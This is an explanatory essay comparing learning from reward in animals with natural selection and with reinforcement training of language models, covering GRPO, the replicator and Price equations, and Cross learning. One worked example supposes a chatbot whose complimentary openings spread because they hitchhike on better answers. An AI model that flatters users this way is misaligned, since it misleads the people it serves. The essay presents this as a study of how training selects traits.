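# Reinforcement learning as selection by consequences, in animals and in AI training

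## Background: reinforcement, natural selection and training by reward

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. An animal or a computer program takes actions, and those that turn out well become more frequent. Psychologists have studied this in animals since the 1890s. AI developers use a mathematical version of it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models' initial training on text. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes it as a standard stage of training that uses a fast-growing amount of computing power.

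Natural selection works in a similar way. Organisms differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. The psychologists B. F. Skinner and Donald Campbell held that learning from reward is itself a form of selection, one that acts on behavior within a single lifetime.

### Learning from consequences in animals

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. In one box a cat could open the door by pulling on a wire loop. At first the cats squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at everything within reach, until one of these movements happened to catch the loop. One cat took 160 seconds to get out on its first trial, 30 on its second and 90 on its third. Its useless movements gradually dropped out, and by the last few of its 24 trials it needed six or seven seconds.

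The law of effect came from such experiments, and Thorndike (1911) stated it in full in *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur when it does, while those followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Timing also matters a good deal. Thorndike expected a cat to learn fastest if the door opened one second after the cat turned a button, and almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

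Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Such states only roughly match what is good for the animal. Food satisfies a hungry animal and keeps it alive, but overeating and alcohol also satisfy people. Many conditions that are useful to a species give its members no satisfaction.

Skinner dropped satisfaction from the definition of reinforcement. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an American Scientist article, he called a consequence reinforcing if it raises the probability of further responding, whatever the animal may feel. His standard subject was a hungry pigeon that pecked a plastic disc and got a few seconds' access to a tray of grain. A single delivery of grain right after a peck raised the rate of pecking, an effect called operant conditioning. When Skinner disconnected the tray,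 the rate fell back to its original level or below, an effect called extinction.

An operant is a class of behavior that has a common effect on the environment and changes in frequency with its consequences. In Thorndike's box, a cat could work the loop by clawing it, biting it or rubbing against it. These movements use different muscles, but they all open the door, so they count as one operant.

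### Natural selection

Natural selection requires variation, differential success and retention. Suppose some moths in a wood are pale and others dark, birds find the pale ones more easily, and young moths inherit their parents' color. Dark moths then leave more descendants, and their share of the population grows from one generation to the next, even though no moth has changed color and no breeder has selected the dark ones.

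The cat in the box partly fits this outline. Its movements vary, and only some of them open the door. Retention fits less easily, because a clawing movement leaves no offspring. Instead, a lasting change in the cat makes the same sort of movement more likely next time.

### Training by reward

In machine learning, the counterpart of the cat's habits is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*). A reward is a number that follows the action, and training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

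Suppose a policy chooses among three actions in a single situation, such as three levers that a rat can press or three stock answers that a chatbot can give. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their mean rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the most frequent action has the lowest mean reward. The policy's average reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41.

Programs seldom store such probabilities directly. More often they compute a score for every action and convert the scores with a function called softmax:

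probability of action i = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the score of action i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the actions. Scores of 0, −0.51 and −0.92 have exponentials of about 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 2, gives the probabilities in the example. Under softmax, no action has a probability of exactly zero, and raising one action's score lowers the probability of every other action.

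According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), policy gradient methods are the most common algorithms for training language models by reward. Such a method samples actions from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) toward the better-scoring ones. Raw reward is a noisy guide for this. If all rewards are positive, the update makes even a poor action more likely whenever the program samples it. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average reward in that situation. The difference is the action's advantage. In the example, the advantages are −0.21, 0.09 and 0.39. Jensen notes that a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged, and it can make individual updates less erratic.

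For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the action is the whole completion, or all the text the model produces in reply. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. At each training step, the model produced eight answers to each of 16 new questions. Only correct answers earned reward. If two of the eight answers to a question are right, they score 1 and the other six score 0, so the group average is 0.25.

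The step then turns these rewards into advantages. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of spread; *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the formula. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then changes the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The updated model answers the next 16 questions, and the cycle repeats. The arithmetic runs lasted 100 updates.

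*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training technique, describes two limitations of GRPO. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so any rambling in a correct answer gets as much credit as the calculation. Thorndike's cats had a milder form of the same problem, since whatever else a cat was doing when the door opened was also soon followed by food.

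### The replicator equation and the Price equation

Two equations from evolutionary theory make the comparison between learning and selection exact enough to check. The replicator equation describes how the shares of different types in a population change when some types do better than others:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the type's payoff or fitness, and f̄ is the average payoff in the population, Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ. A type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, describe this as still the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which one individual's success can depend on what the others do. They stress that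 the equation assumes types differ in growth only because of their payoffs. It can predict the wrong outcome if one type would multiply faster even without the interaction that the payoffs describe.

For the three actions, "share" means probability and "payoff" means mean reward, so the margin fᵢ − f̄ is the advantage. Training proceeds in separate steps, so the example uses a step size of 0.1, which sets how far one update moves the probabilities. Each update multiplies each action's probability by 1 + 0.1 × advantage. This multiplier is the action's relative fitness, its new share divided by its old share.

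| Action | Probability | Mean reward | Advantage | Relative fitness | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.979 | 0.4895 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.009 | 0.3027 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 1.039 | 0.2078 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the average reward rises from 0.41 to about 0.415. Action 1 remains the most likely after one step, but its lead over the other two has shrunk.

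The replicator equation follows the types themselves. The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, follows the average of any measurable property that they have:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. Each member i of a population has a trait value zᵢ, and the average of these values is z̄. Δ is a change from the old population to the new one, so Δz̄ is the change in the average and Δzᵢ is the change in trait value from member i to its offspring. The relative fitness wᵢ is the share of the new population descended from i divided by i's share of the old one, and its average is always 1. E is an average weighted by each member's share of the old population. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of w and z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when members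 with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the part of the change that comes from some members gaining share and others losing it. E(w Δz), the transmission term, is the part that comes from differences between offspring and their parents. For moths whose young have exactly their parents' color, the transmission term is zero.

Suppose that actions 2 and 3 share a trait that action 1 lacks. If the actions are a chatbot's stock answers, for example, both might open with a compliment to the user. The trait's value, z, is 1 where the trait is present and 0 where it is absent, so its average is the trait's share, which starts at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The average of w × z is 0.3 × 1.009 + 0.2 × 1.039 = 0.5105. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.5, leaves a covariance of 0.0105. An answer that opens with a compliment still does so after the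 update, so the transmission term is zero, and the share of complimentary answers rises from 0.5 to 0.5105. The share rises because the better answers contain a compliment, whether or not the compliment earned any of the reward.

Transmission can matter when the trait is inside the model. Soubki and colleagues give the example of a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept. An update may change how the model represents that concept, so the same prompt and completion can then have a different trait value.

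The Price equation is an identity, true of any two collections whose members can be matched up. This makes it general, but it predicts nothing until something else supplies the fitnesses. The theorist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the opponent. Gardner replies that this answer is useful to anyone who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation's use is to define selection in general terms, both in biology and outside it. Even on Gardner's view, the equation does not identify what makes one action's share grow and another's shrink, such as the birds in the moths' case or the algorithm that adjusts the chatbot's parameters.

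That difference raises the question of whether learning from reward is a case of selection, as the spread of dark moths is, or only shares some arithmetic with it. A second question is what the answer would tell us about a trained model's motives. A model that reliably gives high-scoring answers may be acting on habits that happened to score well in training, or it may choose those answers because it expects them to score well.

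## Skinner and Campbell: learning as a second kind of selection

Skinner at first described reinforcement and natural selection as similar processes, and later as two kinds of one process. He made the earlier comparison in *Science and Human Behavior*, a 1953 textbook now available online (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). He wrote that a genetic mutation's consequences determine whether it lasts, and that "in certain respects" the same is true of a new form of behavior. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, suggests that this may be the first time Skinner compared the two. Catania also sees the textbook as a turning point, after which Skinner treated behavior as part of biology and no longer modeled its study on physics.

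Skinner later dropped the qualification. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), a short article in *Science*, he called operant conditioning "a second kind of selection by consequences". Skinner (1984) kept that wording when he republished the article with commentaries from other scholars.

### Species, individuals and cultures

Skinner held that selection by consequences works on species, on individuals and on cultures.

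| Level | What varies | Consequences that matter | How a variant lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Inherited traits, including innate behavior | Survival and reproduction | Parents pass on genes |
| Individual | What one organism does | Reinforcement | The behavior stays in the organism's repertoire |
| Culture | The practices of a group | The group's success in solving its problems | Members pass on the practice |

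A single piece of behavior can have causes at more than one level. Natural selection explains why ducklings tend to move toward large moving objects. N. Peterson showed in 1960 that getting close to such an object also reinforces whatever the duckling did to get there. Either process keeps the duckling near its mother.

Reinforcement needs varied behavior to work on. Skinner thought this variety had evolved too, as behavior not strongly tied to any particular stimulus. Babies babble, for example, and other people's reactions reinforce some of the sounds, which develop into speech. Cultures in turn depend on what individuals learn. When someone finds a better way to make a tool, the better tool reinforces that person's use of the method. But Skinner thought the method contributed to the culture's evolution only through its effect on the whole group.

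Operant conditioning is the only one of Skinner's three kinds of selection that is fast enough to watch from moment to moment. A psychologist can see a pigeon's behavior change in one session, whereas biologists and anthropologists mostly have to reconstruct how a species or a culture changed. Skinner acknowledged that reinforced behavior lasts in a different way from genes and cultural practices, and because of this difference, critics dispute whether learning is a case of selection.

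### Past consequences in place of purpose

Skinner called selection a causal mode, meaning a distinct way in which some events cause others. In classical mechanics a cause acts directly on its object, as when one billiard ball hits another, but selection involves no such push. The deliveries of grain that explain a pigeon's pecking are over by the time the bird pecks again. Skinner therefore objected to the phrase "selection pressure", which suggests a force. He thought that consequences change people so that they behave differently afterwards, and he rejected the idea that people store information about past consequences and look it up when they need it.

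This approach avoids an old difficulty with explaining behavior by its purpose. The food a cat gets by pulling a wire loop comes after the pull, so it cannot have caused it. Skinner said the cat pulls the loop because food followed similar movements in the past. He explained innate behavior the same way. A spider builds a web because webs caught food for earlier spiders, and the food kept them alive.

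Skinner's 1953 book gives the example of a man who walks down the street to mail a letter. The walk looks the same whatever its purpose. Skinner argued that to name the purpose is to point to the consequences that have followed such walks before. The man usually knows this history better than an onlooker, but he still infers his purpose from it and can be wrong. He may carry a letter and mail it, yet take this walk mainly because he has often met someone important to him on the way.

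An animal also doesn't have to understand how its behavior is connected with the reinforcer. Skinner described giving pigeons a little food every 15 seconds regardless of what they were doing. Whatever a bird was doing when the food arrived became more likely, so the bird was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. Pigeons ended up hopping from one foot to the other, bowing or turning sharply to one side, although none of this affected the food. Such rituals were less likely with 60 seconds between deliveries, because the effect of one delivery had largely worn off before the next. Skinner noted that this weakness comes from learning fast. Coincidences would seldom mislead an animal that needed three reinforcements before its behavior changed.

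Skinner also meant selection to replace the idea of a designing mind. Darwin's theory explained species without a creator. Skinner thought that reinforcement could explain voluntary behavior without a creative mind, and that cultural selection could explain social practices without an original social contract. *A brief survey of operant behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) summarizes this idea as "selection replaces creation". Moore (2017), in *Behavioral Selection by Consequences*, concludes that psychologists should stop looking for mental causes that precede behavior and study its history of selection.

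Skinner was right that future food cannot cause a present movement, but this does not rule out every kind of purpose. A cat could form an expectation of food from past experience, and that expectation could help to cause the pull that follows. Skinner replied that talk of goals adds nothing, because the history of reinforcement already accounts for the behavior. His reply is convincing as long as the expectation and the history lead us to predict the same actions, but it is weaker if an animal can combine separate experiences and act to get a consequence that has never followed that action before.

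Skinner admitted in 1981 that nobody had yet found the physical basis of operant conditioning. Darwin had been in a similar position with inheritance. As Moore recounts, Darwin guessed that tiny particles called gemmules collected an organism's characteristics and carried them to its offspring. The guess was wrong, but the theory of natural selection survived because it required only some form of inheritance. Skinner also wrote that selection occurs in living things and in machines that living things make, and that people can program a computer to model natural selection or operant conditioning.

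### Where reinforcers come from

Skinner defined a reinforcer by its effect on behavior, which doesn't explain why food has that effect. He proposed that the effect evolved. An animal whose behavior is readily reinforced by food will learn efficient ways of getting it, and the animal does even better if food is reinforcing mainly when it is hungry. Skinner reasoned the same way about water, sexual contact and escape from injury.

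Animals could have evolved to eat a certain food simply because eating it helped their ancestors survive, without the food reinforcing any behavior. Once the food does reinforce behavior, any action that leads to it becomes more frequent, including actions that no ancestor ever performed. Skinner saw this as the origin of new ways of gathering, processing and eventually growing food.

A reinforcer is a stand-in for survival and reproduction. An animal cannot wait to see how many descendants it leaves before it learns which actions were useful, but it can taste food at once. The stand-in works only while it is linked to survival and reproduction. Skinner gave the example of sugar, whose strong reinforcing effect must have been an advantage until a few hundred years ago. Now that people grow and refine sugar on a large scale, the effect far exceeds any biological need, and human genes have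 not adapted. Sex likewise reinforces behavior unrelated to having children.

Other reinforcers are harder to explain. The tinkle of a bell or the sight of a bright object can reinforce a baby's behavior. Skinner suggested that a general capacity to be reinforced by feedback from the environment would prepare an animal to handle its surroundings before it needed anything from them. That is plausible, but one could tell a similar story about almost any reinforcer. Skinner conceded that evolutionary explanations do not help an experimenter identify a reinforcer in advance, so the experimenter has to test it on the animal.

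In a later preface, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues*, Skinner wrote that natural selection has a serious limit, because it "prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the selecting past". Learning partly makes up for this. The foreword to a reprint of Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969) quotes an example from his 1953 book. An animal can inherit a tendency to salivate when certain chemicals touch its mouth, because those chemicals stay the same from one generation to the next. But the appearance of food changes, so each animal has to learn to salivate at the sight of it.

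Learning has a similar limit because it also works from past consequences, which is why a pigeon keeps pecking for a while after the grain stops. It also depends on reinforcers that evolved under older conditions, so in a changed environment an animal can become skilled at getting something that no longer benefits it.

### Campbell's blind variation

Campbell, a social psychologist, came to selection through the theory of knowledge. He asked how living things had progressed from some virus-like ancestor to a modern physicist without anyone ever giving them knowledge of the world. He worked out an answer in papers published in 1956, 1960 and 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the 1974 paper gave the subject its name, evolutionary epistemology. Campbell's final paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), reprints the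 core of the 1960 argument.

Campbell described a process he called blind variation and selective retention. He held that every genuine gain in knowledge, and every improvement in an organism's fit to its environment, depends on it. Natural selection and trial-and-error learning are examples. Immunity is another, because the body produces many different antibodies, and when one happens to bind to an invader, the body makes more of that kind.

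Campbell argued that discoveries must start with blind variation, meaning variation produced without foresight of what will succeed. A learner that already knows enough to pick the right action gains no new knowledge by picking it. New knowledge goes beyond what the learner could foresee, so the attempt that succeeds is as blind at the start as the attempts that fail, and the environment determines which one succeeds.

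Trials can be blind without being random or making every option equally likely. A policy that tries three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 may have learned those probabilities over a long history of training. Its trials are still blind if it lacks the information that the least likely action brings the most reward. People with a practical problem seldom try things at random either. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an entry in an online work on systems theory, follows Campbell in tracing their expectations to the remembered successes and failures of earlier trials. This defense makes the thesis hard to refute, since any sign of foresight can be attributed to some earlier blind search.

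Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue more generally that selection is a form of explanation in its own right, and that biology is merely where Darwin discovered it. When a process regularly meets some requirement, as a practiced cat regularly opens its box, accident could explain one success but not the regular pattern. Guidance could explain the pattern, but the guidance must itself be explained by either accident or earlier selection. On this view, learning does not have to match evolution in every detail, so its lack of any counterpart to genes does not matter.

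Their argument does not establish Skinner's thesis. It places selection somewhere in the history of a successful action without specifying where. A bridge may stand at the first attempt because an engineer did the calculations, and the relevant selection may have occurred in the history of engineering or the evolution of the brain. The argument also applies to much besides learning. One of its examples is gravel at the edge of a road, where stones stay once they arrive, while tires keep disturbing those in the middle. Skinner limited selection to living things and their machines. If gravel also counts, calling learning a kind of selection does little to distinguish it from other processes.

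### Selectors inside the organism

Much of what animals and people do involves no visible trial and error. They see a path and take it, or think of a plan and reject it without trying it. Campbell treated sight and thought as shortcuts that spare the organism from trying everything and suffering the results. He claimed that every shortcut is a product of earlier blind variation and selection, and that each also contains its own process of variation and selection, in which something else stands in for the real consequences.

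A radar transmitter sweeps its beam across the sky without aiming at any particular airplane. When the beam hits one, it reflects back, so the operator can locate the airplane without going out to search. Campbell understood vision and the echolocation of bats in a similar way. For him, the pure case of trial-and-error learning was therefore a blind animal, which has to explore by moving around.

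An inner criterion that stands in for the environment is usually called a vicarious selector, and reward is one example. The preface to Campbell's last paper quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, as saying that the sensations of reward and punishment evolved, and that through them the rules of learning select behaviors "on behalf of natural selection". Skinner's evolved reinforcers select behavior in the same way.

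Principia Cybernetica Web describes vicarious selectors as a nested hierarchy, because a selector can itself vary and undergo selection. Suppose someone looking for food finds a red berry. They may reject it immediately because they remember a similar berry making them ill. If not, they may taste it and spit it out because it is bitter. If it tastes pleasant, it may still make them ill and leave a memory for next time, or kill them if it is poisonous enough. Each inner test is quicker and safer than the one it replaces, but each can be wrong. For example, the person may reject a harmless berry because it looks like one that made them ill.

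A selector is also never the only influence on what lasts. Campbell's example was the killer whale and the shark. Hydrodynamics helped give them similar shapes, but each animal's shape also reflects its ancestry. Similarly, what an animal learns depends on its body, nervous system and existing habits as well as on the reinforcer.

### The puzzle box on both accounts

Skinner and Campbell would largely agree about how Thorndike's cat learned. They would both describe its learning as a form of selection and attribute food's power to reinforce its behavior to natural selection among its ancestors. They would not assume that the cat worked out how the door opened.

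Skinner and Campbell would differ over why the cat began its first trial by squeezing at the gaps in the box. Campbell could say that the cat had already tested the walls by sight and ruled out the solid parts. Skinner would say that squeezing through gaps had led to escape before, for this cat or its ancestors, so the sight of a gap now made squeezing likely.

The difference is larger if the box holds a person. Suppose she sees the loop, follows the cord to the door with her eyes, imagines pulling it, and gets out at the first attempt. On Campbell's account, she tried several movements in her head, and her knowledge of cords and doors eliminated those that would fail. Skinner would point to the cords she had pulled before and the explanations she had heard. He used the term rule-governed behavior for actions that follow instructions instead of the person's own trials. In his foreword to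 *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, David Palmer gives the example of a driver who gets to Boston by consulting a map, not by making a series of gradually better trips.

Skinner accepted that the person in the box had thoughts. As Palmer explains, he regarded private events as further behavior, to which the same principles apply. But he denied that a thought could be the origin of the action, because the thought and the pull both come from the same history. For Campbell, the inner trial helps the person solve the problem, and without it she would have to test her ideas on the box itself, as the cat did. The two also disagreed about memory. In his 1960 text, Campbell describes knowledge as a "stored program" for dealing with the environment, the kind of language Skinner rejected.

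Suppose the cord also runs to a bucket of water above her head, and she has never pulled such a cord or been warned about one. If she leaves the loop alone, Campbell can say that an inner selector rejected the pull before she made it. Skinner can reply that she has seen buckets tip over and has felt cords move the things they were tied to. He would still have to explain how those separate experiences combined to stop an action that had never had a bad result. One individual could repeat what had worked, while another with the same record of rewarded actions first checked what the action would do.

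## Cross learning and the replicator equation

Skinner and Campbell compared learning with evolution verbally. In the 1950s other researchers began to write the law of effect as a rule for changing probabilities. In one version of that rule, the expected change on each trial exactly equals the change given by the replicator equation, a model of natural selection.

### Bush, Mosteller and Cross

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller set out their stochastic learning theory in a 1951 article and a 1955 book. The theory is stochastic because it gives each response a probability and leaves the actual response to chance. Flood (1952) describes the central assumption in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*. An animal repeatedly makes one of a fixed set of responses. The probabilities of its responses on the next trial depend on their current probabilities, the response it has just made and the event that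 followed, such as a reward or no reward. Earlier trials matter only through the current probabilities.

In the simplest models, each event moves a response's probability a fixed fraction of the way toward a limit. If a reward moves the probability of the rewarded response a tenth of the way toward 1, a probability of 0.2 rises to 0.28 after one reward and to about 0.35 after two. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied their model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training, and people doing verbal learning or choosing between two options.

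Flood hoped that such fractions would be constants of the organism, like its mass, so that a researcher could measure them in one experiment and use them to predict the results of another. Flood imagined measuring a man and a rat in the same way, then predicting how much each would win in a game they played together.

The economist John Cross took the theory into economics. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, used it to model firms, including a monopolist. In the rule that economists now call Cross learning, the size of the reward decides how far the probabilities move. Suppose the learner chooses action j and gets a reward u between 0 and 1. With a step size of α, the update is:

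chosen action: xⱼ becomes xⱼ + αu(1 − xⱼ)

every other action: xᵢ becomes xᵢ − αuxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i. The chosen action's probability rises by a fraction αu of its distance from 1, and the other probabilities shrink by the same fraction, so the total stays 1. A larger reward produces a larger change, as Thorndike's law requires, and a reward of zero produces none.

Cross's rule has no punishment and no baseline, so a poor action becomes less likely only when the learner chooses a different action and gets a reward for it.

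### The expected change

The average reward appears nowhere in the rule, but it appears as soon as we ask what the rule does on average. Let fᵢ be the mean reward of action i. On any trial the probability of action i can change in two ways:

- With probability xᵢ the learner chooses action i, and the average change in xᵢ is then αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ).
- With probability xⱼ the learner chooses some other action j, and the average change in xᵢ is then −αfⱼxᵢ.

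The expected change weights each case by its probability:

E(Δxᵢ) = xᵢ · αfᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · αfⱼxᵢ

Both terms contain αxᵢ, so we can take it outside:

E(Δxᵢ) = αxᵢ (fᵢ − xᵢfᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼfⱼ)

The last two terms in the brackets together make up the average reward over all the actions, f̄. This leaves:

E(Δxᵢ) = αxᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Apart from the step size, the right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation. The baseline arises because the actions compete for a fixed total probability. An action's probability rises when the learner chooses it and falls when the learner chooses another, so on balance it rises only if the action's expected reward is above the learner's average.

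In the three-action example, the probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mean rewards were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, so that the learner receives 1 on 80% of the trials in which it chooses action 3, for example. With a step size of 0.1, a single trial has four possible results.

| Result of the trial | Chance | New probability of action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
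|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 pays 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Action 2 pays 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Action 3 pays 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| No reward | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of the four, weighted by chance | | 0.4895 | 0.3027 | 0.2078 |

The expected changes are −0.0105, +0.0027 and +0.0078, the same as the replicator equation gave for this example. But no single trial is close to the average. The probability of action 3 rises by 0.08 on 16% of trials, falls by 0.02 on 25% and doesn't change on the rest.

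The expected gain in average reward is the step size times the variance of the mean rewards, here 0.1 × 0.0549, or about 0.0055. It is positive as long as the learner still uses actions that have different mean rewards. A single trial can still lower the policy's average reward, which drops from 0.41 to 0.389 if action 1 is rewarded.

This reliable improvement on average is uncommon. Tilman Börgers, Antonio Morales and Rajiv Sarin showed in 2004 that a learning rule's expected performance can improve from each period to the next in a constant environment only if the rule is a generalized form of Cross learning. Norman (2023) cites this result in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, a paper about pricing algorithms.

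### Börgers and Sarin's theorem

The derivation covers one trial. Over many trials, chance outcomes change the learner's policy, which affects the actions it tries next, so early luck could move the policy far from the replicator equation's solution. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that this becomes unlikely if the steps are small enough.

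They considered learners playing a game, in which the reward for an action can depend on what the other player does. In the two-player version that Norman gives, each learner corresponds to one evolving population. The learners' policies and the replicator equation start from the same probabilities. As the step size α shrinks toward zero and the number of trials m grows so that mα approaches a fixed, finite time t, the policies after m trials converge in probability to the replicator solution at time t. This means that for any fixed margin, however small, the chance that the policies differ from the solution by more than that margin goes to zero.

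Small steps keep a learner closer to the replicator equation because luck averages out over more trials. One unit of time is 10 trials at a step size of 0.1. At 0.001 it is 1,000 trials, each of which moves the policy a hundredth as far. In the three-action example, under the replicator equation, the probability of action 3 rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 in one unit of time. A learner with a step size of 0.1 would typically miss this value by around 0.1, which is more than the whole predicted change. With a step size of 0.001, it would typically miss by around 0.01.

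Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) illustrate the theorem with simulations in their survey *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. They had pairs of Cross learners play three simple games with a step size of 0.001. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learners' paths followed the replicator curves closely in all three games.

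A more recent proof, in *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026), covers a version of the Cross update with a small added pull toward a fixed mix of actions. The pull acts like a steady trickle of mutations in biology, which keeps any type from disappearing completely. Over any finite time, the modified rule approaches a replicator equation with a mutation term as the steps shrink. The proof also allows for randomness in the rewards a learner actually gets, whereas much earlier work assumed that learners could use expected rewards directly.

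### Where the link breaks down

The theorem applies over a fixed time as the step size shrinks. A real learner has a particular step size and may keep learning indefinitely, so its long-run behavior can differ. With fixed mean rewards, the replicator equation makes each probability proportional to its starting value times exp(fᵢt), so the probability of action 3 in the example approaches 1. A Cross learner with a constant step size will probably settle on action 3 too, but it can also settle permanently on a worse action.

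In *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, Ianni (2012) emphasizes that Cross learning's long-run behavior may differ greatly from what the replicator equation predicts over a finite time. Ianni studies a rule from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev in which the changes in the action probabilities shrink with experience. We can picture it as an urn of balls, with a different color for each action. The learner draws a ball, takes the matching action, puts the ball back and adds more of that color in proportion to the reward. If 2 of 10 balls are for action 3, a reward of one ball raises its probability from 0.2 to about 0.27, but if 200 of 1,000 are, the same reward raises it to about 0.201.

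Much of the link between learning and the replicator equation returns when the learning steps shrink over time, as they do under the urn rule. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single learner using this rule has zero probability of ending up with an inferior action if every action starts with a positive probability. Ianni found that in games the rule can stay close to the replicator solution indefinitely once it has run long enough and come near a strict equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, either player would lose by changing action alone.

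Bauer and colleagues say that Cross learning departs from the replicator equation much earlier in some games, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Under the replicator equation, the two players' probabilities circle around the point where both choose heads half the time, without getting closer to it. A small random error puts a Cross learner on a different circle, and nothing brings it back. This is compatible with the close match in the survey's simulations, which included matching pennies, because very small steps delay the departure. The pull toward a fixed mix corrects the problem, but slowly. In a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, the modified rule took about 500,000 trials to settle near the equilibrium.

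Other rules in the Bush–Mosteller family differ from the replicator equation even on average. In a working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the learning model's limit is the replicator equation. They report that when these conditions fail, the replicator process still plays an important role, but an effect called probability matching is also present.

Probability matching means choosing an action as often as it is the best one. Suppose a person has to guess which of two lamps will light, and the left one lights on 70% of trials. A person who matches will guess left 70% of the time and be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, whereas a person who always guesses left will be right on 70%. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* reports that psychologists and experimental economists have often observed matching, and shows that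 learning by reinforcement can produce it.

A simple rule shows how. After each trial, the learner raises the probability of whichever side lit up, whether or not it guessed that side. If x is the probability of guessing left, the expected change is:

0.7α(1 − x) − 0.3αx = α(0.7 − x)

The learner therefore drifts toward x = 0.7 and stays near it. Under the Cross rule, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the expected change is αx(1 − x)(0.7 − 0.3), which is positive until x reaches 1. If x is 0, the matching rule brings left guesses back the next time the left lamp lights, but a Cross learner never guesses left again, just as a type with no members has no offspring.

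### Populations of learners

So far, each learner has stood for a whole population. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, studied a large group of Cross learners, each with its own policy. Describing such a group requires the distribution of policies, meaning how many learners have each possible set of action probabilities. Lahkar and Seymour showed that this distribution follows what they call a replicator continuity equation, which tracks how learners move from one policy to another. The ordinary replicator equation describes the group only if all the learners start with the same policy.

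A game with two actions shows why the differences matter. Suppose defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating, as in an example that Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, analyze. A learner that defects with probability x then changes at an average rate of 0.5x(1 − x). Here are three groups that all defect half the time overall:

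| Policies in the group | Average rate of change |
|---|---|
| Every learner defects with probability 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Half defect with probability 0.9, half with 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Half always defect, half always cooperate | 0 |

In the third group, nobody ever tries the other action, so nobody learns that its reward is different. Hu and colleagues point out that such a group never changes, whatever rewards its members get.

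Natural selection would have nearly the opposite effect on the groups. If members passed their policies on to their offspring, the third group would change fastest, because defectors would leave more descendants than cooperators. The first group would not change at all, because its members would have no inherited differences. Unlike Cross learning, which needs variation in what each learner does, natural selection needs variation between individuals.

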